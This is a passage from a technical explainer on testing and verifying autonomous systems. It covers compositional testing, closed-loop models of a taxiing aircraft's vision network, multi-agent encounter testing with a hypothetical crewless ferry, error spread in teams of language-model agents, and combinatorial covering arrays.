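| 1 | Detector, given images | Planner, given invented paths |
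| 2 | Detector and predictor, given images | Predictor and planner, given invented lists of vessels |
| 3 | All three, given images | All three, given images |

The tester also checks the predictor alone. The chains that start from the sensors show how the detector's real errors affect the predictor. The chains that end in an action let the tester create situations that are hard to photograph, such as a list on which a tug changes into a buoy and back, and check whether the planner handles them. If the predictor and planner each pass alone but fail as a pair, the tester knows to examine how they interact.

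Testing ten modules individually and in chains that start at the first module or end at the last takes 27 tests, compared with 55 for every unbroken chain. How many of these tests to run depends on how much risk is acceptable. Porter and colleagues also want testers to corrupt the inputs of whole modules, or remove modules, and measure how much the system's performance falls.

Both errors and statistical uncertainty can grow along a chain of components. If the detector's error rate is uncertain, the mixture of inputs that reaches the predictor is uncertain too, and uncertainty about the predictor's own error rate adds to that. In 2020, Porter and colleagues said that IDA's statisticians had a method that could help propagate uncertainty across separately tested modules, but that the problem was not fully solved.

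Feedback creates a further difficulty. To multiply component results, the tester must know what inputs each component will receive, and on the ferry those inputs depend on what the ferry has already done. A small position error may lead the planner to steer towards a row of moored boats, where the detector makes more errors, which may affect the next turn. No component therefore has a fixed error rate that the tester could measure and then multiply. Porter and colleagues reject purely compositional verification partly for this reason, and end with tests of the complete system. Another option is to put the component measurements into a model that includes the feedback loop.

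### A model of a taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents such a model for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then steers the aircraft left, right or straight ahead, and the camera takes another picture.

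The researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of errors, known as a confusion matrix. They divided the taxiway into five positions and the aircraft's heading into three directions. For each true position and heading, they counted how often the network gave each possible answer on 11,108 images. These are the results for position:

| True position | Images | Correct | Mistaken for centre |
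|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | – |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

The network was right 62% of the time overall, but its accuracy varied considerably with the aircraft's position. It was most accurate when the aircraft was on the centre line, probably because most of its training took place there. It was therefore less reliable at guiding an aircraft back from the far left.

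The model combines this table with the controller's rules and a simple description of how the aircraft moves. Together they form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Software called PRISM then calculates the probability that, within a chosen number of steps, the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees from it.

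For example, suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but pointing left. The network has a 14.8% chance of placing it to the right of the line and a 4.3% chance of reading its heading as straight. If both errors occur, the controller turns the aircraft further left, past the 35-degree limit. The model multiplies the two chances and gets 0.6%. PRISM does the same for every state and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in an error.

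That multiplication assumes that errors in position and heading are independent. If a blurred image tends to cause both, the chance could be as high as 4.3%. Păsăreanu and colleagues made this assumption to keep the model simple and note that a confusion matrix for position and heading together would be more precise.

### Errors that last from one frame to the next

A more serious assumption is that the error at each step depends only on the aircraft's true position and heading, so an error in one image does not make the same error more likely in the next. Real causes of error, such as glare or a wet taxiway, usually last for many images.

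Suppose the ferry's detector misses a certain kayak in 10% of frames, and the ferry gets into trouble if the detector misses it in five consecutive frames, one second apart. If the frames are independent, the probability of missing it in any given five frames is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If instead there is an 80% chance that each miss is followed by another, because the sun is still shining into the camera, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 1 in 24. The detector misses 10% of frames in both cases, so the confusion matrix is the same, but five consecutive misses are about 4,000 times more likely in the second.

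Engineers could reduce this problem by measuring errors on continuous video instead of separate images and adding the previous error to the model's state. They would then need more data, since each state would split into several. They might also need to add a state for the weather to account for glare that lasts for minutes.

The independence assumption also affects estimates for safety features. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of images passed, and among those the network's accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and it stops the aircraft after a set number of rejections in a row. With this check, the model gave lower probabilities of leaving the taxiway and a very small probability of stopping. If the limit were three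 and rejections were independent, the aircraft would stop only 0.6% of the time. In fog, though, an image taken a moment after a rejected one would probably be rejected too.

The researchers also tried to account for the limited number of images by calculating confidence intervals, but their software could not get beyond four steps in two hours. The calculations left out any error that had never appeared in the data. For example, the network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but by the zero-failure rule, that excludes only error rates above about 1 in 700. The whole analysis also assumes that the images are a representative sample and that conditions on the taxiway will not change.

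*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyzes the same aircraft more cautiously. It assumes the worst case, in which the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. Such an analysis does not depend on errors being independent, but it does not give the probability an operator needs to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

### Claims about whole trajectories

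Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that component evidence is not enough for agentic AI systems, which pursue goals through many steps of planning and tool use. They think such systems break several assumptions, including one they call decomposition, which holds that component tests plus a limited set of integration tests can support a claim about the whole system. They say failures often arise from how a planner, its memory, its tools and its users interact. They want testers to validate trajectories, meaning the whole sequence of decisions and their effects, in realistic environments.

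If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, multiplication gives an 82% chance that it makes no mistake. A tester cannot determine from the single-step figure whether the agent's chance of completing the task is higher or lower than this. It could be higher, because the agent may notice a mistake and correct it. It could be lower if the 99% came from tests in which the earlier steps were correct, and the agent does worse after saving an error in its memory.

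*Beyond Component Testing* offers weaker evidence than its claim might suggest. It sorts 262 papers by topic without judging their quality. It counts 105 papers mainly about behaviour and only 14 about whether test results remain valid over time. These counts show what researchers have studied, but not how often agents fail. The paper illustrates its argument with three constructed case studies from medicine, industry and transport, which it labels "not empirical evidence".

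The taxiing model is a partial counterexample, because it calculates a probability for a whole trajectory from measurements of one component. But the calculation also requires the controller's rules, a description of the aircraft's movement and an assumption about how errors follow one another, none of which comes from testing the network alone. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) makes a similar distinction for another taxiing aircraft, treating the accuracy of the network's position estimates as a property of the component and staying on the runway as a property of the whole system. Mirto and colleagues are therefore right that component results do not simply add up, but a good model of the connections between components can sometimes make a system-level estimate possible.

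Such a model is practical for the aircraft because it has only 15 combinations of position and heading and three possible commands. A language-model agent's next step may depend on everything in its memory, so nobody can list its states in the same way. Estimates of such an agent's reliability therefore have to rely much more on trials of complete tasks.

The ferry falls between these two cases. Its lists of vessels and predicted paths are readable, so the operator could build a closed-loop model and check it against a common event. Suppose the model predicts that the ferry will pass within 60 metres of another boat on 10% of staged crossings. In 300 independent crossings, the operator should see about 20 to 40 such passes. A count of 55 would mean the model was missing something, so its estimate for near misses would be doubtful too. A count of 30 would be encouraging but would not confirm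 that estimate, because near misses may depend on long runs of detector errors that ordinary close passes do not require.

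## Testing among other decision-makers

An encounter is a situation in which the system and another decision-maker respond to each other. For example, a kayaker who sees the ferry slow down may decide to cross in front of it, and the ferry may then have to stop. The kayaker's course depends partly on the ferry's, so the tester cannot set it in advance like an ordinary factor such as fog, which the ferry does not affect.

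### When the surroundings respond

The tester can still choose how many boats take part, where they start and who steers them. What the skippers do after that is partly a result of the test, and treating it as a test condition can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator tests two planners, each in 100 encounters with yachts. One planner holds its course for as long as is safe, and the other slows down early.

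| Planner | Yachts that cut across the bow | Passes within 60 metres | Close passes per yacht that cut across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its course | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Slows early | 40 | 8 | 20% |

Slowing early doubles the number of close passes over all 100 encounters. All the close passes involved a yacht that cut across. Slowing early halves the risk when a yacht does this, but four times as many skippers take the chance to do it. A tester who looked only at the yachts that cut across would see the lower risk and miss the increase in their number. A fair comparison has to include every encounter that began in the same way.

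One trial can also alter the next. A skipper who has met the ferry ten times knows that it gives way, so the eleventh encounter differs from the first. Spreading the trials over more days helps when crossings share the same weather, but it does not remove this dependence. Switching between the planners at random each day does not remove it either. A skipper who learns on Monday that one planner gives way may cut across the other on Tuesday, and the trials will then show a smaller difference between the planners than months of separate use would. The operator could recruit new skippers for each planner, or run each planner for a season in a different harbour, but differences between the skippers or harbours may then affect the result.

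### Counting the combinations

Suppose the tester sorts skippers into 12 kinds, according to their boats and how readily they give way, and four other vessels are near the ferry. If only the mix of skippers matters, the number of mixes is:

(12 + 4 − 1)! / (4! × 11!) = 1,365

If position matters too, so that a tug ahead and a kayak behind differ from the reverse, there are 12⁴, or 20,736, arrangements. At 40 crossings a day, trying each one once would take about 17 months. Adding three levels of visibility and five of wind brings the total to 311,040 and the time to 21 years, without varying when each vessel arrives. A fifth vessel would multiply these figures by 12.

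*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez et al., 2021) describes the same exponential growth for a network of satellites. It distinguishes local factors, which belong to one agent, from global factors, which describe how the agents combine and what surrounds them. Each satellite's sensor is a local factor. Testing a single satellite cannot determine whether the sensors together cover enough ground for a mission, which is a global factor.

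A covering array could include every pairing of skippers in any two positions in as few as 144 tests, but some failures occur only when three or more agents interact. Suppose a yacht approaches from the ferry's right. With no other traffic, the ferry turns right and passes behind it. In a separate test, a tug overtakes on the ferry's right while the ferry holds its course. The yacht and the tug also pass well clear of each other when the ferry is absent. Every pair is safe, but when all three meet, the ferry turns right to avoid the yacht and enters the tug's path.

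Porter and colleagues predict that testing systems in pairs will not be enough, partly for this reason and partly because odd behaviour by one pair can disturb other systems. The systems need not communicate or even detect one another, since one machine's ordinary actions may create a situation that another never met in training. People currently resolve many such problems, so the researchers expect more of them as machines encounter each other more often. For example, two ferries with the same software might each wait for the other to go first, whereas two captains would settle the matter by radio.

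### A safety figure belongs to a population

Suppose the ferry keeps a safe distance in 99% of its encounters with cautious skippers and 80% of those with assertive ones. (These figures are invented too.) If 90% of encounters are with cautious skippers, the overall success rate is:

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80% = 97.1%

Over the summer, skippers learn that the ferry always yields, and half of them become assertive. Failures rise from 2.9% of encounters to 10.5%, although nobody has changed the software.

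The ferry's courteous behavior changed the mix of skippers, unlike the fog, which had a similar effect on the near-miss rate but was not caused by the ferry. Even carefully kept records from before the service began would therefore be a poor guide to that mix a year later.

One remedy is to state the claim with the population it depends on. If a is the share of encounters with assertive skippers, the success rate is 99 − 19a percent, which is at least 95% if a is at most about 21%. The operator can then count assertive skippers in service and act before their share gets that high. The operator needs a reasonably large sample to estimate this share. If 10 of 100 skippers are assertive, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, giving a success rate between 95.6% and 98%.

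This calculation assumes that the rates of 99% and 80% stay fixed. They may not, because a cautious skipper who has learned to press on may handle a boat differently from one who has always done so. Assertive skippers may also include some who turn away at the last moment and some who never do, in which case the 80% is an average that can change with the proportion of each.

### Replayed and simulated traffic

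Testers can supply the other decision-makers in four main ways.

| Partner in the test | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | Real movements | Any response to the system |
| Reactive simulated agents | Immediate responses in huge numbers of trials | Responses absent from their rules or training data |
| A varied set of partner policies | Partners with unfamiliar habits | Habits that nobody thought to include |
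| Human participants | Real judgement and learning | Real danger, rare events and large samples |

Replay works only while the system does roughly what the vehicle in the recording did. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested replay outside that condition by giving the self-driving car a new path through recorded road scenes, such as a different turn, a lane change or an earlier stop. A planning program proposed the paths, and people checked that each one was drivable and that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a collision. The car collided with at least one replayed vehicle in 83% of the 2,636 scenes. The researchers deliberately chose scenes that required a response, so replay would do less badly in an ordinary test.

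The simplest reactive agents follow rules. A common choice for road traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model. *Driving is a Game* (2025) explains that this model keeps each car on the centre line of its lane and adjusts only its speed. Such a car can brake for the system under test but cannot steer around it. *nuPlan-R* (2025) describes one such car that forced its way through a junction where a human driver would have yielded.

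These limitations affect test scores. Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) replaced rule-based traffic with traffic models trained on human driving, and found that the rule-based tests had overestimated planners' performance. Some planners' scores fell more than others, which changed their ranking. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), which summarises that work, attributes part of the change to the scoring. Some measures give higher scores to planners that stay close to the recorded human driver's path, which is harder to follow once the other traffic can react.

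The usual test of realism for learned traffic is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. A simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, according to *UniMM* (2025). The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well those versions match what happened, including speeds, distances between vehicles and collisions. The rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). A learned simulator in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) scored 0.7145 and fell behind the leaders mostly on collisions and driving off the road. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the organisers revise the measures every year, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

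In this challenge the simulator also controls the self-driving car, so a high realism score does not show that simulated drivers will react well to a car controlled by something else. Zhang and colleagues tested six learned simulators on their altered scenes, in which the simulator did not control the car. The simulators had far fewer at-fault collisions with the car than replay did, with about 0.14 per scene for the best simulator and 0.98 for replay. The three simulators whose predictions came closest to the recordings also had the fewest collisions, so realism gave some indication of how well simulated drivers would react. But the simulator with the least accurate predictions had the fourth-fewest collisions, well below the number for one that had predicted better.

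Tuning a simulator for realism can make its simulated drivers react less well. The researchers found that the drivers generally reacted better when the simulator updated their plans more than once a second. Earlier work on the Waymo challenge found that simulations were more realistic when plans were updated less than once every two seconds, because frequent updates let small errors build up.

Collision counts are also an imperfect measure of simulated people, because a simulated driver who never caused a collision would get a perfect score, but real drivers sometimes do cause them. If simulated skippers always avoided the ferry in time, the ferry would seem safer than it was. Eight seconds is also short for a harbour, where a ferry moving at 5 metres a second covers only 40 metres in that time.

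### Unfamiliar partners and people

A policy is whatever turns a situation into an action, whether a list of rules or a neural network. Engineers often train a policy by self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. The copies can develop habits that work only with each other. Ferries trained this way might all learn to keep left when passing, and then meet a yacht whose skipper follows the normal rule and keeps right.

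*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that simulated drivers trained by self-play alone scored 0.68 for realism in the Waymo challenge and fell well short in how they accelerated and how close they came to other objects. Adding a little human data raised the score to 0.725. A simulator trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 but had more collisions. A tester might therefore reasonably want to include both the most human-like drivers and the ones that collide less.

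A tester can find out whether a system depends on familiar partners by building a varied set of policies and keeping some of them out of training. The results in *nuPlan-R* allow a small comparison of this kind. As the planner under test, the Intelligent Driver Model scored 72.4 out of 100 among traffic that followed the same model and 70.8 among learned traffic. On another set of scenes, its score fell from 62.3 to 57.5. Part of the fall may have occurred because the learned traffic was harder for any planner to drive among.

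Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gap. One simulator had 0.0125 at-fault collisions with the self-driving car per scene when it controlled both the car and the other vehicles, and 0.142 when the car followed a path supplied from outside the simulator. In two similar simulators, the rate rose fourteen- or fifteenfold. A program that controls all the vehicles can plan their paths together to avoid collisions. But the outside paths were also chosen to create conflicts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the loss of coordination.

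Neither comparison involved people, but the operator needs to know how skippers will behave. Lanus and colleagues recommend two standard designs for separating human from machine effects on a result. In a between-subject design, each person encounters only one version of the system, so differences between people add variation to the results. A within-subject design removes those differences by having each person encounter every version, but people may apply what they learned from one version to the next. For the ferry, the within-subject design is efficient for measuring skippers' initial reactions, while the between-subject design is the safer choice for measuring how they adapt.

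Human trials have limits that better design cannot remove. Researchers may not put volunteers at serious risk, and a skipper who knows that safety staff are watching may be bolder or more careful than usual. A few hundred encounters are also too few to reliably estimate a near-miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Porter and colleagues nevertheless expect simulations to need real people at the controls for the foreseeable future. They argue that a simulation that made the same decisions as a person would require solving artificial intelligence first.

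### When an opponent chooses the conditions

An average failure rate is useful when an assertive skipper is just trying to cross the harbour, but it may be uninformative when an opponent wants the ferry to fail. If a situation occurs on a share w of crossings and the overall failure rate is p, the failure rate in that situation can be as high as p/w. Suppose the ferry meets its limit of one near miss in 1,000 crossings, and two jet skis approach it in a certain pattern on one crossing in 1,000. The ferry could have a near miss every time this happened and still meet its limit. Two people who discovered the pattern could then cause a near miss whenever they liked.

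An opponent may also attack an aspect of performance that the tester did not measure. For example, kayakers could keep a cautious ferry stationary all afternoon without causing a near miss, so its near-miss record would not show the delay.

In an adversarial claim, the operator therefore has to specify what the opponent knows and can do. For example, the operator might report that five experienced sailors, with two fast boats and a copy of the planner's software, failed to cause a near miss in 200 hours. This is useful evidence, but the operator cannot use the zero-failure rule to turn it into a probability, because the sailors chose their attempts instead of drawing them at random. A cleverer team might succeed on the first day. The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing and lists it separately from statistical techniques.

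Opponents also adapt to repairs. Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly an adversary can find a new exploit and how quickly the system's developers can counter it. If opponents found a new exploit every 30 days and the operator took 10 days to counter each one, the ferry would be exposed about a third of the time. If each repair took more than 30 days, it would nearly always be exposed. Hurried repairs may also introduce new faults.

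### Choosing which encounters to test

Since nobody can test every combination of agents, Porter and colleagues propose using network analysis to rank the combinations. The tester draws each system as a point and each way it can affect another as a line, then labels each line with how likely the interaction is, how critical it is to the mission, and how inflexible the parties are. An interaction between two machines would usually count as less flexible than one that involves a person. Experts supply the first labels, and testers correct them as results arrive.

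The network also shows chains of influence. In the researchers' example, a two-step connection matters little because it is unlikely and passes through a person, while a five-step one matters a great deal because it is critical and inflexible. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each machine in a chain passes on a disturbance 90% of the time, the disturbance gets through five steps 59% of the time. If people pass it on only half the time, it gets through two steps 25% of the time.

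Porter and colleagues do not give a formula for combining the labels. A simple approach is to multiply them, here with harm and inflexibility rated from 1 to 5 (all figures invented).

| Encounter | Share of crossings | Harm | Inflexibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second crewless ferry | 10% | 4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Crewed yacht | 30% | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Container ship | 2% | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Second crewless ferry and a kayak | 1% | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |

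The second ferry ranks first, although yachts are three times as common. The encounter with the highest ratings for both harm and inflexibility ranks last because it is rare, so an operator should reserve some tests for severe encounters even when their product is low. The ranking also depends on the quality of the network, which omits any encounter that nobody has imagined. An opponent can also make a rare encounter common. The researchers call network analysis a young method with many open statistical questions.

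After the ranking, the tests become steadily more realistic and more expensive:

1. Testers run simple simulations of the highest-ranked combinations in as many conditions as they can, looking for odd behaviour.
2. They repeat the interesting cases in detailed simulations.
3. They use those results to choose a few live trials.

In 2020, nobody knew how much detail the simple simulations needed. Porter and colleagues thought it might be easiest to keep the machine's real software and simplify its surroundings.

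They also recommend a regular live exercise in which many autonomous systems operate together. Testers would let encounters arise rather than plan individual trials, then check whether the simulations reproduced what had happened. Every machine would have to record its own data. Such an exercise is a good way to discover surprises, but they would be hard to explain because too many things vary at once, so controlled trials would have to follow.

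A harbour authority could hold such an exercise every year for all the crewless vessels in its waters. The older vessels would need to take part too, since a new vessel can change how they behave. A central organiser would also save effort, because a single test of one company's ferry with another company's tug would serve both companies.

### How errors spread in teams of agents

Teams of language-model agents are easier to experiment on than harbours, because a researcher can run the same task twice and change only one message. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, using questions that require facts from several documents. They built teams from three language models in six arrangements, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. Each team answered every question once with correct information and once with an error inserted. The experiment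 had two versions, one in which every agent that used the shared input received the error and one in which only one agent did.

When the error was in the shared input, accuracy averaged over the six arrangements fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The smaller drop is the better measure of how errors spread, because an error in the shared input reaches every agent directly. The larger drop shows the effect of a common-mode failure. Similarly, if a harbour broadcast the wrong position for a sandbank to ten ferries, the ferries could not correct the error by comparing their information.

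The team's arrangement also mattered. With one of the smaller models, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh of interlinked agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with rounds of feedback. More capable agents were not reliably more robust. The largest model was the most accurate on correct information in every arrangement, but its teams' accuracy fell by 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained an error.

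The researchers then tried to predict these effects from measurements of individual agents. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input did, and combined the results along the routes that messages took. In a simplified version, if one agent passes on 60% of a change and the next passes on 50%, the chain passes on 30%. Changes that reach an agent by two routes add together. The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a model that ignored the routes. But the average error in predicted effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved only from about 0.25 to 0.23.

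A tester could therefore use this method to identify which team to worry about, but not to estimate how often it would fail. The method predicts changes in the content of answers, as scored by another language model, and a changed answer is not always wrong. It was more useful for finding faults. When the researchers disabled one agent, the method identified the source 77% of the time, while checking each agent's output against its normal output did so 43% of the time. In a separate repair experiment, restoring the one agent the method selected raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an undamaged team.

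*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, which compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving each the same computing budget. It reports that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator that checked the agents' work amplified them 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on an analysis of the text the agents produced. Independent agents exchange no messages, so the 17.2 cannot mean that errors passed from one agent to another.

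The share of tasks that failed changed much less. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, independent teams 63.0% and coordinated teams 53.7%. The measured amplification had no significant effect on success once the researchers had accounted for other differences between teams. The type of task mattered far more. A coordinator raised the average score by 81% on financial analysis but halved it on a planning game in which each step depended on the one before.

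## Covering combinations of conditions

Every condition added to a test plan multiplies the number of possible situations. A tester who cannot try them all can still try every combination of a few settings. If a ferry fails whenever fog coincides with heavy traffic, any trial that includes both may reveal the fault, whatever the wind, tide or hour.

A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of settings of any t factors appears at least once. This one has strength 2, with three factors at two levels each:

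| Test | Visibility | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Light | Day |
| 2 | Clear | Heavy | Night |
| 3 | Fog | Light | Night |
| 4 | Fog | Heavy | Day |

These three factors form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of settings, which makes 12 combinations in total. Each test covers three of them, and the four tests together cover all 12. Fewer than four tests would not be enough, because each test covers only one of the four combinations of visibility and traffic.

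This is the same pattern as the four-run design that misled the tester about the camera lens, so it is no better at separating effects. It also omits four of the eight three-way combinations, including fog with heavy traffic at night.

### Why the number of tests stays small

If every factor has v levels, any t factors have v^t combinations of levels. Each test covers only one of these, so an array of strength t needs at least v^t tests. With ten levels per factor, that means at least 100 tests for pairs, 10,000 for four-way combinations and a million for six-way ones. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) therefore advise testers to use no more than eight to ten levels per factor in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

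Adding factors increases the number of tests much less, because each test includes a combination from every group of factors. Suppose a tester picks settings at random for many two-level factors and wants to cover all three-way combinations. Each test has a one in eight chance of including any particular combination, so on average it covers an eighth of those still missing. Doubling the number of factors creates about eight times as many combinations, but 16 more tests are enough to cut the number missing to an eighth. Each further doubling also adds about 16 tests, so the total grows with the logarithm of the number of factors. For n factors with v levels each, the size of an array that covers all t-way combinations is roughly proportional to v^t × log n.

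Software that chooses the tests carefully needs far fewer than random selection does. For ten factors with four levels each, Kuhn and colleagues covered every three-way combination in 151 tests, whereas random selection took more than 900. The same guide gives these examples:

| System | All combinations | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on-off text settings | 1,024 | – | 13 | – |
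| 34 on-off switches | 17 billion | – | 33 | 85 |
| 9 phone options with 3 to 5 settings each | 172,800 | 29 | 137 | 625 |

Going from 10 on-off factors to 34 multiplies the number of combinations by about 17 million but adds only 20 tests at strength 3. The phone has far fewer combinations than the switch panel, yet it needs more tests because its options have more settings.

The Department of Defense's estimate of billions to trillions of combinations counts differences in quantity, distance and timing as well as the conditions themselves, but the Department does not show the calculation. The panel's 17 billion settings fall within that range, so a total that large does not by itself make coverage impractical. Unlike the panel's two-position switches, however, wind speed and sun angle vary continuously. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and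 Gallo, 2004) considers a system with 20 inputs at ten levels each and estimates that covering all four-way combinations might take 20,000 tests. At 40 crossings a day, the ferry would need about 16 months to run that many tests.

Some combinations cannot occur, such as dense fog with a dazzling low sun. If the operator deleted a test containing both, the array would lose every other combination in that test. Software for building arrays can instead accept a list of impossible combinations and cover the rest without them.

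### The six-factor finding

A covering array of strength 4 can miss a fault triggered only by a particular combination of five settings. The array's usefulness therefore depends on how many factors real failures involve, which NIST began to investigate in 1999. For each recorded failure, researchers counted the conditions needed to trigger it. If a microwave oven fails only when its power is on high and its timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

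Kuhn and colleagues collected results for six kinds of software.

| Software | Source of failures | One factor | Up to two | Up to four | Most factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Product recalls | 66% | 97% | 100% | 4 |
| Web browser | Bug reports | 29% | 76% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | Bug reports | 42% | 70% | 96% | 6 |
| NASA scientific database | Development error reports | 68% | 93% | 100% | 4 |
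| Network security | Products in use | 17% | 62% | 98% | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Errors planted by researchers | Not reported | 53% | 89% | 5 |

No failure involved more than six factors, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports none since. The agreement across such different programs is impressive, although Kuhn was an author of the studies behind five of the six rows.

The counts could be wrong in either direction. Some browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions were necessary, so the researchers counted the doubtful ones. As a result, a few failures counted as needing six conditions may need fewer. For medical devices, only 109 of 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. If the other failures were hard to explain because many conditions had to coincide, the medical figures are too low.

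Failures that require many conditions are also less likely to be seen. If every factor has ten equally common settings, a fault that needs two particular settings appears in one use in 100, while a fault that needs six appears in one in a million. Bug reports would then contain far more two-factor failures even if the program had equal numbers of both kinds of fault. Exhaustive testing does not have this bias, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cites several studies in which four-way to six-way coverage found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But researchers can test exhaustively only when the number of combinations is small.

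The finding may reflect how people write programs. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, where the program tests a condition before choosing what to do. Of these, 74% depended on a single variable and 99% on four or fewer, although one depended on 19. If few decisions combine many variables, few faults should need many variables to trigger them. The ferry's detector has no such short conditions. Its output can depend on thousands of pixels together, so this explanation gives no reason to expect that six factors would be enough to trigger any of its faults.

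### Evidence from autonomous systems

The early evidence includes one autonomous system, the Remote Agent, which planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that kept the planner from producing a correct plan or any plan at all, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface. The study, summarised in the 2004 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, did not cover combinations of three or more inputs. The Remote Agent was an expert system built on knowledge written by people, so it is poor evidence about learned components.

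NIST's *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal self-driving car crash as a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. That count depends on how an analyst divides up the scene. Another analyst might combine the truck's colour and the sky into one factor, low contrast, or add the car's speed. Analysing one crash afterwards cannot show how many factors such failures usually involve.

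In a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues that NIST summarises, covering arrays of strength 3 found every type of fault the researchers had listed for automated driving systems. Random testing and search-based testing, which uses earlier results to look for worse ones, did not find every type in every experiment. In a 2022 study, Birkemeyer and colleagues deliberately altered driver-assistance software and found that tests chosen to cover interactions detected the changes with much less effort. Both results support using covering arrays to find faults, but they do not show that six factors are enough for a learned detector, because finding one example of each listed fault does not rule out unlisted ones.

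NIST calls the assurance of autonomous systems with neural networks an unsolved problem, but suggests testing all five-way to seven-way combinations of conditions, or measuring how many of them existing tests cover.

A tester who does not know what strength is needed can start with pairs and raise the strength until a round of tests finds no new failures, then perhaps go one level further. Kuhn and colleagues suggest this because, in the software they studied, each increase in strength above 2 found fewer new failures. For the ferry, a round without new failures would be weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that failures of learned components follow the same pattern.

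### Measuring the coverage of existing data

Any set of tests includes some combinations, even if nobody designed it as a covering array. Testers can therefore measure coverage when building an array is impractical, as Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, propose. The t-way combination coverage of a data set is:

coverage = t-way combinations in the data / t-way combinations that are possible

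Five two-level factors, for instance, form ten pairs with four combinations of levels each, so a data set that includes 30 of the 40 combinations has 75% pairwise coverage.

Ordinary test plans can cover most pairs of conditions but far fewer of the larger combinations. In NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples*, one conventionally designed set of tests for spacecraft control software covered 94% of pairs, 67% of four-way combinations and 54% of five-way combinations. Measuring coverage also identifies the missing combinations, so a tester can add them.

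This kind of coverage is especially useful for learned components. Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests have run, but a neural network runs much the same calculations for every image. Combination coverage describes the inputs, so testers can use it without understanding the network, but someone has to record the conditions in each image.

For a learned component, the operator also wants to know whether service brings combinations that were absent from training. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures this with set difference combinatorial coverage:

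new share = combinations in service but not in training / combinations in service

A result of 0 means that training included every combination found in service, and 1 means that it included none. Here are invented records for the ferry's detector:

| Boat | Visibility | Time | In training images | In service images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | Clear | Day | Yes | Yes |
| Under way | Fog | Day | Yes | Yes |
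| Under way | Clear | Night | Yes | Yes |
| Drifting | Clear | Day | Yes | Yes |
| Drifting | Fog | Day | No | Yes |

The training images include 9 of the 12 possible pairs, or 75%. They lack drifting boats in fog, drifting boats at night, and fog at night. Only one of the ten pairs in the service images, a drifting boat in fog, is new, or 10%. If the harbour authority forbids crossings on foggy nights, the 10% figure is more relevant, because the lack of training images of fog at night does not affect it.

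Neither figure reflects how often each combination occurs. The new share would be 10% whether drifting boats in fog appeared in one service image or in half of them, so the operator also needs to compare frequencies.

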